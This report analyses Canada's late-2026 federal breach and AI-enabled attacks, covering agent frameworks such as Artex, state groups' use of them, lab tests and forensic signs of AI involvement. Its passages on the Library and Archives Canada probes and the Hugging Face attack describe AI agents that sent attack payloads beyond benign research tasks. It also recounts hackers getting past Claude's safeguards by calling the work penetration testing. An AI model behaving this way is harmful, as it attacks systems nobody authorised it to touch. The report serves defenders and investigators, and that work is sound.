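The November advisory refers readers to the October bulletin for protective measures. Most of the bulletin's advice would have been sound before AI agents existed. It recommends that organizations use phishing-resistant sign-in checks, patch internet-facing systems promptly, remove services they no longer need, limit what each account can reach, watch their logs for unusual sign-ins and keep tested backups offline.

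To address the attackers' speed more directly, the agency also advised organizations to decide in advance who may cut off an account or a network, and to practise for incidents that unfold within hours. If only one senior official can order a ministry's permit site offline and she is asleep, a three-hour attack could be over before she wakes up.

### The June statement on frontier AI

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) had given a similar warning five months earlier, in a 24 June statement on frontier AI. The statement followed a joint one by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The Cyber Centre wrote that attackers were already using AI to produce more convincing phishing messages, voice scams and deepfakes, to combine weaknesses, and to help less skilled people carry out more sophisticated attacks.

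Combining weaknesses, or vulnerability chaining, means using several flaws together when none would be enough alone. For example, one flaw on the permit site might reveal the names of staff accounts, and another might allow unlimited password guesses. A busy ministry might put off fixing both, but an attacker who notices them could keep guessing passwords for the named accounts. A language model can help by searching a long list of minor flaws for combinations that a person would miss.

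Chaining flaws differs from linking the stages of an attack, which may require only one flaw. The agency stressed the linking of stages in October and November.

The times in the two warnings also differ less than they appear to. In June the agency wrote that AI had cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours in some cases. In November it gave a figure of minutes, but for reconnaissance and exploitation, which come early in an attack. Defenders still have the time the intruder then spends exploring the network, so both figures could have been true in the same month.

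In a June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security discussed AI models in general and named no attack tool. The agency took part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software. *Frontier artificial intelligence*, the agency's guidance cited in the statement, warns that attackers may exploit flaws faster than software makers can publish fixes. Installing fixes promptly would not help in that case, and the agency told organizations, especially those running critical infrastructure, to be ready to operate while compromised or disconnected.

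### How the tools are built

Artex, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI have the same general design. A language model plans the attack, runs existing security programs to carry out a step, reads the results and chooses the next step. Good network scanners have existed for decades, so the model can use those and make some of the decisions that the person running them used to make.

Artex divides this work among agents, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz, summarized in IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). The operator supplies a target and an objective. A "planner" agent picks the next step, and "worker" agents carry it out with ordinary programs. Every result goes into a shared record of the systems and weaknesses found so far.

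If someone gave such a tool the permit site as its target and the beekeepers' archive as its objective, one worker might find that the upload component is out of date. The planner could then have another worker check for the known flaw. If that attempt failed with an error, the error would go into the record too, and the planner could try a variation or turn to another part of the site. Because the record is shared, several workers can follow different leads without repeating one another's work.

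Artex has no AI model of its own. It can connect to OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, according to an FBI alert quoted in *Canada’s Cybersecurity Agency Says It’s Tracking ‘Ongoing’ AI Agent Cyberattacks* (LeBrun, 2026), but attackers mostly choose Chinese models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI examined attacker-controlled Artex installations and found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. These models are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no guardrails in them when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

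This makes Artex hard for an AI company to stop, because a customer whose account is closed for abuse can connect it to another model. It also means that an investigator who identifies the tool still has to identify the model.

The tools make so many attempts that they set off defenders' alarms, although Greig adds that their speed makes it hard for defenders to keep up. The Cyber Centre wrote in October that capable defenders could detect much of the activity for now, but that it would probably become more targeted and less visible.

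### Who made them, and how attackers have used them

An account called Autumn-27 published Artex on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Wiz dates the release to July 2026 and Greig to August. Greig names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Artex is meant for penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In September it won a penetration testing contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

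Attackers quickly adopted Artex. IntelFusions reported traces of it in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October. By 8 October, when the developer closed the source code to the public, other people had copied it more than 12,000 times. He acknowledged that malicious actors had abused the tool but denied responsibility for their crimes, and he eventually removed the project from GitHub.

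Many of those copies probably belong to people who were curious or wanted to test their own systems. But the FBI warned on 13 November that Artex was still available despite its withdrawal, through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. Censys, a company that surveys the internet, had found more than 1,600 publicly visible Artex control panels, and there are likely many more behind firewalls.

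According to the FBI alert, various attackers had used Artex since at least August against governments, banks, hospitals, energy companies and others. Amazon described one operation in which the attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the models that searched for more credentials.

CyberStrikeAI comes from a developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, and PentAGI from a group called VXControl. Both are openly available, and their developers describe them as security testing tools. Government warnings have concentrated on Artex, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also warned about PentAGI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026), CISA knew of incidents at every level of American government and in critical infrastructure. The Canadian agency contributed to that alert, so the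 alert is not wholly independent confirmation of the Canadian advisory. CyberStrikeAI's 28% share shows that many people run it, but not what they use it for.

CISA said that these tools make intrusions faster and broader without changing the attackers' methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view on 24 November, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and that Artex was the most prominent framework, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

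### Microsoft's findings on state-backed groups

Skilled attackers use Artex too. In *What defenders need to know about ARTEX*, published on 25 November, Microsoft (2026) named six groups that had abused it to speed up work they already did: reconnaissance, attacking passwords and other credentials, and exploiting web applications.

The best known of the six is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that US agencies believe broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Microsoft said that Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, both backed by the Chinese state, had added Artex to their tools (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*). Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are linked to North Korea, and Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state.

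Storm-3358, the sixth group, seems to be motivated by money. Faisal's *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (2026) lists it with the state-backed groups, but Microsoft had called it financially motivated in *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) and said that it began using Artex against the financial sector in October.

Microsoft cited as evidence several campaigns it had reported in the preceding weeks. Attackers had used Artex to search public code repositories for passwords and keys left there by mistake, to compromise suppliers and reach their customers, and to scan for vulnerable systems.

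Storm-0940's campaign has the most published detail. Microsoft blamed the group for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026). The group used Artex to reach more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments in a cloud service) at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026).

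Most of the targeting failed (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). But in several cases the group gained privileged access, the kind an administrator has, less than three hours after first targeting an organization. It also secured a way to keep that access at many organizations.

The three hours are better evidence that AI mattered than the more striking sign-in rate. An ordinary script can try passwords at thousands of organizations, but getting from a working password to administrator access takes judgement. A skilled person could do this in an afternoon at one organization, but probably not at many at once.

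The FBI and the Cyber Centre both repeat the figure of under three hours, but they probably took it from Microsoft, in which case all three are reporting one company's finding. Faisal reports that some groups gain privileged access within minutes.

Wiz found some support for this in its own investigations, where an attacker whose servers and methods overlapped with Storm-0940's used Artex against software companies. The agent downloaded code and technical documentation exposed on the companies' websites within minutes of first contact, and attacked afterwards. An ordinary script could have downloaded the files, but it could not have planned an attack around them.

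This is a large change from the spring. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported only "early threat actor experimentation" with AI agents. By November, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, was describing sustained operations "that run with minimal human intervention". The Cyber Centre's account, in which people still oversee the work, sounds more cautious, but it is compatible with Moses's if overseeing an operation means setting a goal and occasionally checking the results.

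None of this makes Salt Typhoon a suspect in Canada, because financial criminals and North Korean groups use the same tool. The Cyber Centre does, however, regard Chinese state actors as the greatest continuing cyber-espionage threat to the country, and export permits would interest spies.

### Controlled tests

In a real attack, an outsider can seldom tell how much of the work the AI did. A laboratory test avoids this problem because the testers choose the target and can watch every step.

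The Netherlands' national cyber security centre tested Artex on an outdated server running GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. Artex took over the server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The server resembled the beekeepers' unpatched permit site. The test supports the agencies' warnings about speed and cost, but it is a single result on an easy target.

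The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, set two OpenAI models a much harder problem and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated network, in this case a company's, built for practice attacks. The institute had hardened it against attack and had not planted a way in, though designers of such exercises often do.

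The institute reported that the two models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, and that both did original security research. It put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. In the institute's view, the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber capability.

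The test conditions favoured the models. The models ran with their safeguards off, so the result shows what they can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given them extra access at the start, which makes the test weaker evidence of their ability to break in from outside.

The lack of active defenders may matter most for a comparison with Canada. On Zero Energy, a model could generate any amount of conspicuous activity without anyone cutting it off. On a federal network, the Cyber Centre's staff would be looking for that activity. They did detect it in the Canadian case, but only after someone had reached the NEXCOL files.

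The British test also used different AI from most of the known attacks. The FBI found attackers running Artex mainly with cheap DeepSeek models, and Britain's cyber agency saw them exploiting old weaknesses. The institute tested two of the strongest models, which did original research. If the intruders in Canada used a typical Artex installation, the Dutch test is the better guide to what they could do. The British test suggests what attackers may be able to do once models of that strength become cheap and easy to run without safeguards.

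### From the tools to the Canadian networks

The table sets the warnings beside the reported attacks and the tests. None of its entries describes the intrusion into Canadian federal networks.

| Stage | What agencies warned | What attackers reportedly did | What the tests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Can take minutes instead of days or weeks (Cyber Centre, November) | Storm-0940 used Artex to identify targets | Little, since the British test gave the models extra access at the start |
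| Finding a weakness | AI agents can find weak points in a network (Cyber Centre, November) | An Artex agent collected code and documentation that software companies had exposed | OpenAI's models did original research on a network with no planted way in |
| Exploiting it | Can take minutes instead of days or weeks (Cyber Centre, November) | Storm-0940 tried 2,900 sign-ins a minute; most of its targeting failed | Artex took over an outdated server in 35 minutes |
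| Moving through the network | Artex could explore networks and seek greater access (Cyber Centre, October) | Storm-0940 gained privileged access in under three hours in some cases | OpenAI's models compromised a hardened network that had no active defenders |
| Taking data out | Artex can automate this stage (FBI) | Attackers used Artex in thefts of data from several industries | Control of a server, as in the Dutch test, would let an intruder copy its files |

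The Canadian record does not identify the tool the intruders used. Artex is the most common tool, with 46% of the infrastructure, but that is not the probability that the intruders used it. The percentage covers only servers around the world that the Cyber Centre was able to identify. It would leave out a group that wrote its own software or hid its servers well, and a group capable of getting into federal networks is more likely than most to have done so. The probability also depends on whether the attackers used an AI-enabled tool at all, which officials have said only "appears" to be the case.

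Because the tools are easy to get, their use in Canada is more plausible, but the attackers are harder to identify. Thousands of copies of Artex are in circulation, so almost anyone could have run it, and its presence doesn't point to a particular intelligence service.

The tests are similarly limited because they show only that AI could have carried out most of an intrusion like this one. That makes the government's claim plausible, but a person with a stolen password could also have reached the NEXCOL files. Investigators would need traces from the federal systems to tell which happened.

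There is some evidence of AI-enabled attacks elsewhere in Canada. Bell Canada, the telecommunications company, announced on 20 November that an "agentic threat actor" had broken into its systems and stolen data about business customers, LeBrun reported. This makes it more plausible that a similar attacker got into federal networks the same month, but nobody has publicly connected the two.

The Cyber Centre has been tracking activity against Canadian organizations from servers running Artex, and it notifies the organizations it sees attackers targeting. It could therefore check whether any of those servers had contacted NEXCOL or another federal system. Officials have not said whether any did.

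## How investigators can tell that attackers used AI

An AI model used in an attack usually runs on a computer outside the victim's network, so investigators rarely see it at work. The victim's servers record only what reaches them, such as a page request, a sign-in or a command. Investigators have to infer from those records whether AI played a part, or get better records from the attacker or the company that runs the model.

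### Signs in the victim's own records

Speed is the most obvious sign of AI use, but it is a poor one because ordinary scripts are fast too. A wide range of targets is not much better. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the Chinese scanning the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had warned about targeted government departments, federal political parties, the House of Commons and the Senate. That was almost two years before the release of Artex, the most common AI attack tool.

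Investigators can learn more from how an intruder reacts to failure. Suppose the beekeepers' permit site rejects an uploaded file with an error message, and four seconds later the intruder uploads a new file that corrects exactly that error. If this happens twenty times in a row, a language model is a good explanation. A script could do it only if its author had foreseen all twenty errors, and a person could not work that fast.

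Researchers have seen this kind of persistence in real traffic. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied the public records of urlquery.net, a service that visits web addresses to check whether they are safe. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone used the service on 6 March 2026 to look for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The visitor first asked for the data directly, then went through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small custom program into a web address. The researchers took this for an AI agent that escalated each time it failed. A resourceful programmer could have thought of all three steps, so the sequence suggests an AI agent but doesn't prove it.

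Even fast, varied attempts can be ambiguous evidence of AI use. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. Just before trying a crude attack on the site's database, the agents sent nine requests in about 35 seconds with odd values where the number of a US state belonged. A model may have improvised these values, but security testers also use ordinary programs that run through a prepared list of them. The researchers wrote that they could not tell what the nine requests were for without seeing the agents' reasoning.

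Known tools can also leave traces, such as a typical file name, a default setting or the network address of a server that runs them. Security staff call these traces indicators of compromise, and others can use them to recognise the same attacker or tool. A victim can find them in its logs if someone has told it what to look for. But an attacker can change the file names, or plant another group's traces to mislead investigators. Even a genuine trace of Artex would not show how much of the work the operator handed to it.

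If the intruder leaves a script behind, the code may contain signs that AI wrote it. Language models tend to write tidy programs with a comment explaining every step, and they sometimes call functions that do not exist. However, some people also write tidy code. A more serious problem is that programmers of all kinds now write code with AI, so an intruder may have asked a chatbot for the script months earlier, or copied it from a website, and then carried out the whole attack by hand. The absence of these signs does not rule out AI either, since an attacker can tell the model to leave out the comments.

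A government that has been attacked can look for all of these signs itself, and Canada's is fairly well equipped to do so. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence*, the agency's monitoring software logs which programs start on a computer, which program started them, and what they connect to. The agency's staff use these records to write rules that flag suspicious behaviour, such as a web service suddenly opening a command window.

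In the article's test, the agency had one of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8, draft detection rules and another, Mythos, try to get past them. Renaming a file was enough to evade the original rules, but the revised ones caught every variant tried. The whole process took less than an hour instead of several hours to a week, and produced eight new rules for analysts to review. Because the rules are based on what a program does, they work equally well against a person and an AI agent, but are of little help in telling which one was responsible.

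### Evidence that others hold

Attackers sometimes leave their working files exposed. During the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the security company HiddenLayer noticed two public code repositories where the attacking agent was storing material. The company catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510, including the agent's tools, the output of its commands, and stolen files with most of their contents intact. There were also four different systems for controlling hacked computers, which a human team would have had little reason to write.

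Files on an attacker's server can show what the attacker built and whom they stole from. But the files can mislead, because several attackers may share a server, and it may hold tools that nobody used on the victim in question. To find such a server, a government also needs luck or help from police in the country where it is located. The FBI learned which AI models attackers preferred by examining Artex installations that the attackers controlled.

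The best evidence of how much an AI model did is usually in the logs of the company that runs it. These can contain the operator's instructions, the model's replies and the time of each. But a security firm testing a client's network with permission would leave very similar logs, so the AI company has to work out whether a customer who claimed to be doing this was telling the truth. If the attacker downloaded a model and ran it on private machines, no AI company has logs of the attack.

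Complete logs can also be too large for people to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, but OpenAI gave it access to the full data for only two days. The attack had involved 1,200 agents and tens of thousands of messages. According to BetaKit, METR had to rely on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the messages, and said the agents' biases and hallucinations had affected its findings. A victim government would face the same problem, and would first have to persuade or compel the company to share the data.

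### The attempts on Library and Archives Canada

Two months before the November disclosure, Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack the collection search website of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. Cable and colleagues found the activity in the files of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. The agents had apparently sent their requests through the archive and read what came back. The archive kept copies of the results, so outsiders could study them months later.

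The archive captured 899 requests to the Canadian site on 28 May and 9 June 2026, part of a search for data on divorces in Canada between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen requests carried attack payloads, which are inputs designed to exploit a flaw. The researchers called the attempts rudimentary, and all of them seem to have failed.

The main evidence for AI is that the visitors behaved like agents that Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI. Both went through Arquivo.pt, aggressively collected obscure information and probed for security flaws. The dates also fit. A swarm of agents was active on a public wiki from 24 May to 22 June, a period that includes both Canadian dates, and OpenAI has confirmed that the swarm was its own. In their earlier report, Cable and colleagues linked that swarm to an attempt by agents to hack Data USA, a public statistics site, on 28 May.

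Transluce had more evidence in the Department of Education case, where the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI models find facts online. The question was which of four US states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", presumably for OpenAI. Anyone could have added that tag, but nearly all the tagged requests used the values needed to answer that one question.

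AI agents are a better explanation for the Canadian requests than a person, because the requests match the other incidents. A family historian might well write a script to collect a few hundred old divorce records, but an innocent hobbyist is unlikely to have sent thirteen attack payloads or taken the roundabout route through a Portuguese archive. An impatient hobbyist with some hacking skill is harder to rule out.

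It is harder to say whose agents they were. The researchers did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". They had the same trouble with a case in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, in which something split a program across 42 web addresses to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The entry reads "Model and operator unknown". In another case, which involved public benchmark runs, the lab could name models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok.

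OpenAI said it was aware of reports that its models had attempted "to access publicly available information from Canadian government websites", according to *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the findings and had given an initial briefing to the Canadian officials conducting the government's own review. OpenAI neither accepted nor denied responsibility, and it did not mention the thirteen payloads. It was well placed to determine whether its models were responsible, because it could compare its logs with the times of the 899 requests.

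Transluce alerted the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first requests, according to *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security acknowledged reports of suspected AI agent activity and said, "There is no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time." The CSE said that public-facing government sites routinely receive such requests and that this "does not, on its own, indicate a successful cyber incident", according to *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026).

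Both agencies addressed whether anyone had broken in, but neither confirmed or disputed that the visitors were AI agents. The government's own logs are better evidence of whether there was a compromise than Transluce's data. The researchers had cautioned in their urlquery report that public traces are incomplete and that they could not rule out successful attacks by other routes.

The library may have been less able than the researchers to tell that AI was involved. Its logs would probably have shown requests from a Portuguese archive for divorce records, a few of them malformed. Anyone reading those logs in June would have had little reason to connect them to OpenAI. Transluce could make the connection because it had collected similar traffic aimed at many other sites.

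No published evidence connects this episode to the November breach, and the two have little in common beyond the suspicion that AI was involved. The agents in the spring were apparently trying to answer a question from public records, and failed. In the autumn, someone accessed restricted export files in NEXCOL, and officials blamed "malicious cyber threat actors".

The library case complicates the later finding. If agents given harmless tasks will send attack payloads, then signs of an AI agent in NEXCOL's logs would not be enough to show that anyone had ordered an attack. Investigators would also want to know what the intruder looked for and what it did with the files. An agent that ignored the public pages and copied permits for armoured vehicles would be hard to explain as a research assistant that had strayed from its task.

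### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, probably associated with Chinese state-sponsored groups, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack around 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was testing the target's defences. Anthropic estimated that 80 to 90% of the operation took place without human involvement, according to The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter.

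None of the 30 targets could have produced that estimate, because each would have seen only the actions that reached its own network and could not have told which of them a person had ordered. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, so the hackers' instructions and Claude's actions all passed through the company's systems. Its staff could see where a person had stepped in and how much Claude had then done unaided.

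The percentage is inexact because it depends on what one counts. Suppose a person performs ten of the hundred steps in an attack on the beekeepers' archive. If those ten include choosing the ministry, approving the break-in and deciding which permits to keep, the person made most of the important decisions. Anthropic also could not see work that the hackers did without Claude, so the AI's share of the whole campaign may have been lower.

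Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published few indicators of compromise. Without network addresses or file fingerprints, other organizations could not search their logs for the same hackers, and outsiders had little evidence for checking Anthropic's account. The complaint is fair, especially as Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it was describing. But indicators would mainly have helped outsiders check whether the campaign happened and whom it hit. A list of network addresses can't show whether a person or Claude chose the next step, so the 80 to 90% figure would still have depended on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. To check that figure, an outsider would have needed access to the logs, as METR had for two days in the Hugging Face case.

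### What would support Ottawa's finding

As of 5 December, no federal body, including the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, had published its reasons for thinking that the November intruders used AI. Anthropic gave more detail in 2025, when it explained what the hackers had told Claude and how much of the work it thought Claude had done.

The table lists what would make the Canadian finding convincing, and who would be likely to have it.

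| Kind of evidence | What would support the finding | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and reaction to failure | Attempts on NEXCOL that correct each error within seconds, in ways no prepared list would cover | Global Affairs Canada, the Cyber Centre and possibly Shared Services Canada |
| Traces of a known tool | Files or settings typical of the tool, together with contact from a server that was running it that day | The Cyber Centre |
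| Scripts left behind | Code with a model's habits, written for NEXCOL's particular layout during the attack | Global Affairs Canada and the Cyber Centre |
| The attacker's own server | NEXCOL documents stored beside an agent's plans and command output | Police, a security company or an allied agency |
| The AI company's logs | Instructions about federal systems, at times that match the government's records | The company, if one was running the model |

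The government could gather the first three kinds of evidence itself, and it probably based its announcement on some mixture of them. A match between federal logs and the Artex servers that the Cyber Centre tracks, together with unusually quick and varied attempts, would justify the official word "appears" but nothing stronger. An AI company's logs would probably have let officials be more specific about what the AI did, although they may have such logs and not have disclosed them.

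A combination of these signs would be much stronger evidence than any one alone. A fast pace could come from an ordinary script, and a tool's trace could come from someone else using the same server. If an AI company's logs recorded its model composing a particular request at 2:14 a.m., and NEXCOL's logs recorded the same request arriving a second later, there would be little doubt that the intruder had used the model. The match would cover only the stages of the intrusion in which that model took part, so the intruder might still have done other stages by hand, such as stealing a password the week before.

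The government's evidence may also be scattered among its own agencies. In October 2025 auditor general Karen Hogan reported that they coordinated badly when an attack got through. *Feds respond ineptly to cyberattacks, auditor general finds* (Reevely, The Logic, 2025) describes one attack in which the CSE could not get key information for a week and the department under attack had trouble getting technical support. Hogan blamed Shared Services Canada for both problems. The agency had also not finished a basic inventory of government devices that it had been working on since 2017.

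There is no public evidence of a similar delay in November 2026, and the agencies had a year to improve. But evidence can be lost within a week, because busy servers often overwrite their most detailed logs and a capable intruder will try to delete them. If records from NEXCOL reached the CSE late or incomplete, investigators could have lost the second-by-second timing that best distinguishes an AI agent from a script, while still having enough to establish which documents the breach affected.

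## AI's reported role in other government breaches of autumn 2026

Several other governments reported AI-enabled attacks in the same months as Canada. News coverage most often compares the Canadian breach with attacks on the European Commission, the European Union's executive branch, and on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits. Officials in Brussels and London made firmer claims about AI than Canadian officials did, and the British government hinted at the reasons for its claims. US intelligence agencies confirmed a breach in November that press reports link to Artex.

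### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, after an initial investigation. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission took several applications offline and had restored most by 19 November, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered questions about the attack. The disruption reportedly lasted more than ten days and affected the systems staff use for pay, leave, medical reimbursements and translation, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

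Regnier said without qualification, "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Associated Press' *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported a cyberattack using an AI tool.

Regnier also called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which suggests that software produced most of it. A person could still direct every step of an attack "done with AI tools". He did not explain which he meant or tie AI to a particular stage of the attack. He said the tool was publicly available but declined to name it.

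An EU official told Politico, which broke the story, that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, had identified Artex. In a blog post on 4 November, CERT-EU had judged it "highly likely" that attackers had used Artex in "its constituency", meaning the institutions it protects, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). CERT-EU did not confirm any attack on the Commission.

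CERT-EU's post is probably better evidence than Regnier's confirmation, because the agency does the technical work and stated how confident it was. Regnier, a spokesperson, was certain about AI, while the specialists were only nearly certain about Artex. That difference is understandable, because he spoke two weeks after they wrote, and investigators can be sure that attackers used AI before they know which program ran it.

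The known damage grew after the first announcement. On 19 November, Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole". Four days later, the Commission warned users of EU Academy, a website with courses on EU policy, that the attackers had taken personal data, including names and email addresses. The two statements are compatible because the site serves people outside the EU institutions. Regnier did not say how many people the leak affected or whether the campaign was under control.

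He also declined to say who was behind it, and he knew of no ransom demand. That is weak evidence against extortionists, who usually ask for money, although criminals can also sell what they steal.

Reporters asked why the Commission had not disclosed the attack earlier. Regnier replied that publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective, and that "there was no hiding whatsoever". Canadian officials have said little about the tools and have not given a similar reason.

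### Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

The attack on the DWP took place on Thursday 26 November, and the department shut down its online services as a precaution. People receiving universal credit, pensions or personal independence payment (a disability benefit) could not make new claims or update existing ones online, but payments continued. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, dates the shutdown to Friday 27 November. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, dates it to Thursday and says the services were still down on 1 December.

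On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack using AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said, "we are confirming that ..." (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

The Prime Minister's Office made the weaker claim in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which said that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools had enabled it. Work and Pensions Secretary Pat McFadden also left some room for doubt, telling MPs, "We believe that this was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools."

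The office's wording is the safer guide to what investigators knew. Burnham spoke only four days after the attack. He first described an indication, but by the end of his answer he was calling it a confirmation, and nothing he told the committee explains the change. The Commission waited four weeks before it confirmed anything in public.

Unlike the Canadian government, the British government has given a reason for suspecting AI. Speed is weak evidence on its own. The "nature" of the activity could be much stronger, but Burnham did not describe it.

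He was also describing activity that defenders saw "when the attack became apparent", which may exclude quieter earlier steps such as reconnaissance. He did not specify at which stage the attackers used AI. As Martin noted, he also did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself.

To support his case, Burnham told the committee that more AI-assisted attacks were reported to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The reports came from public bodies and companies. They make it more plausible that the DWP's attackers used AI, but they are not evidence from the department's systems. Some of the increase may have come from victims recognising AI more readily, because security agencies in several countries spent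 November warning about Artex.

The government has not named a suspect, and McFadden said attribution would take time. The government also has not said which agency made the assessment about AI, but it was probably the National Cyber Security Centre or the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, since both are investigating. The department has found no evidence that customers' data was lost, although some of the affected systems held personal data.

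### United States intelligence agencies

On 24 November the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, confirmed a breach of an unclassified system. The system handles open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public sources. Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that, according to a source, no other systems were at risk.

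The link to AI comes from a New York Times story published the same day, which The Straits Times reprinted as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). According to the reprint's summary, which The Straits Times labels as AI-generated, the attackers may have used Artex. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed who was responsible.

*China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (YAC News, 4 December 2026) cites officials as saying that China-linked hackers used Artex against the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, but adds that some of the intrusions are unconfirmed. YAC News is a small outlet, and a claim this large needs better support. For now, the possible use of Artex against the intelligence system is the American case most worth comparing with Canada's.

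| | Canada | European Commission | Britain's DWP | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | NEXCOL; unauthorized activity on other federal networks | Personnel applications; EU Academy website | Online benefits and pensions services | Unclassified open-source intelligence system |
| Date | NEXCOL breach found 25 November, after weeks of wider activity | Detected 22 October | Attacked 26 November | Confirmed 24 November |
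| Claim about AI | "Appears" to involve AI-enabled tools (Chief Information Officer) | "Done with AI tools" (Regnier) | AI use "suggested" (Burnham's office); "confirming" (Burnham) | May have involved Artex (press) |
| Reason given | None | None by Regnier; CERT-EU reportedly identified Artex | Speed and nature of the activity | Unclear |
| Stage tied to AI | None | None | None | Unclear |
| Data | About 125,000 documents affected | Names and email addresses taken; number unknown | No evidence of loss by 30 November | Some unclassified information exposed |
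| Attackers | Not named | Not named | Not named | China suspected, unconfirmed |

### A common attacker or a common tool?

The evidence that the Canadian, American and British breaches involved the same tool is not strong, and the evidence that they involved the same attacker is weaker. The Irish Times placed the Canadian breach in a "wave" of attacks and mentioned the other two beneath the headline, which could easily give readers the impression that one group was attacking Western governments in turn.

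US agencies confirmed their breach on 24 November, Global Affairs Canada found its own the next day, and the DWP was attacked the day after that. The timing looks suspicious, but for the first two we know only when the breach was confirmed or found, not when the intruders got in. The FBI and the Cyber Centre had both warned about Artex earlier in November, which probably led security staff in many countries to check their logs. Staff who search in the same week will tend to find intrusions in the same week, whoever is responsible. The attack on the Commission also falls outside this cluster, since it came a month earlier.

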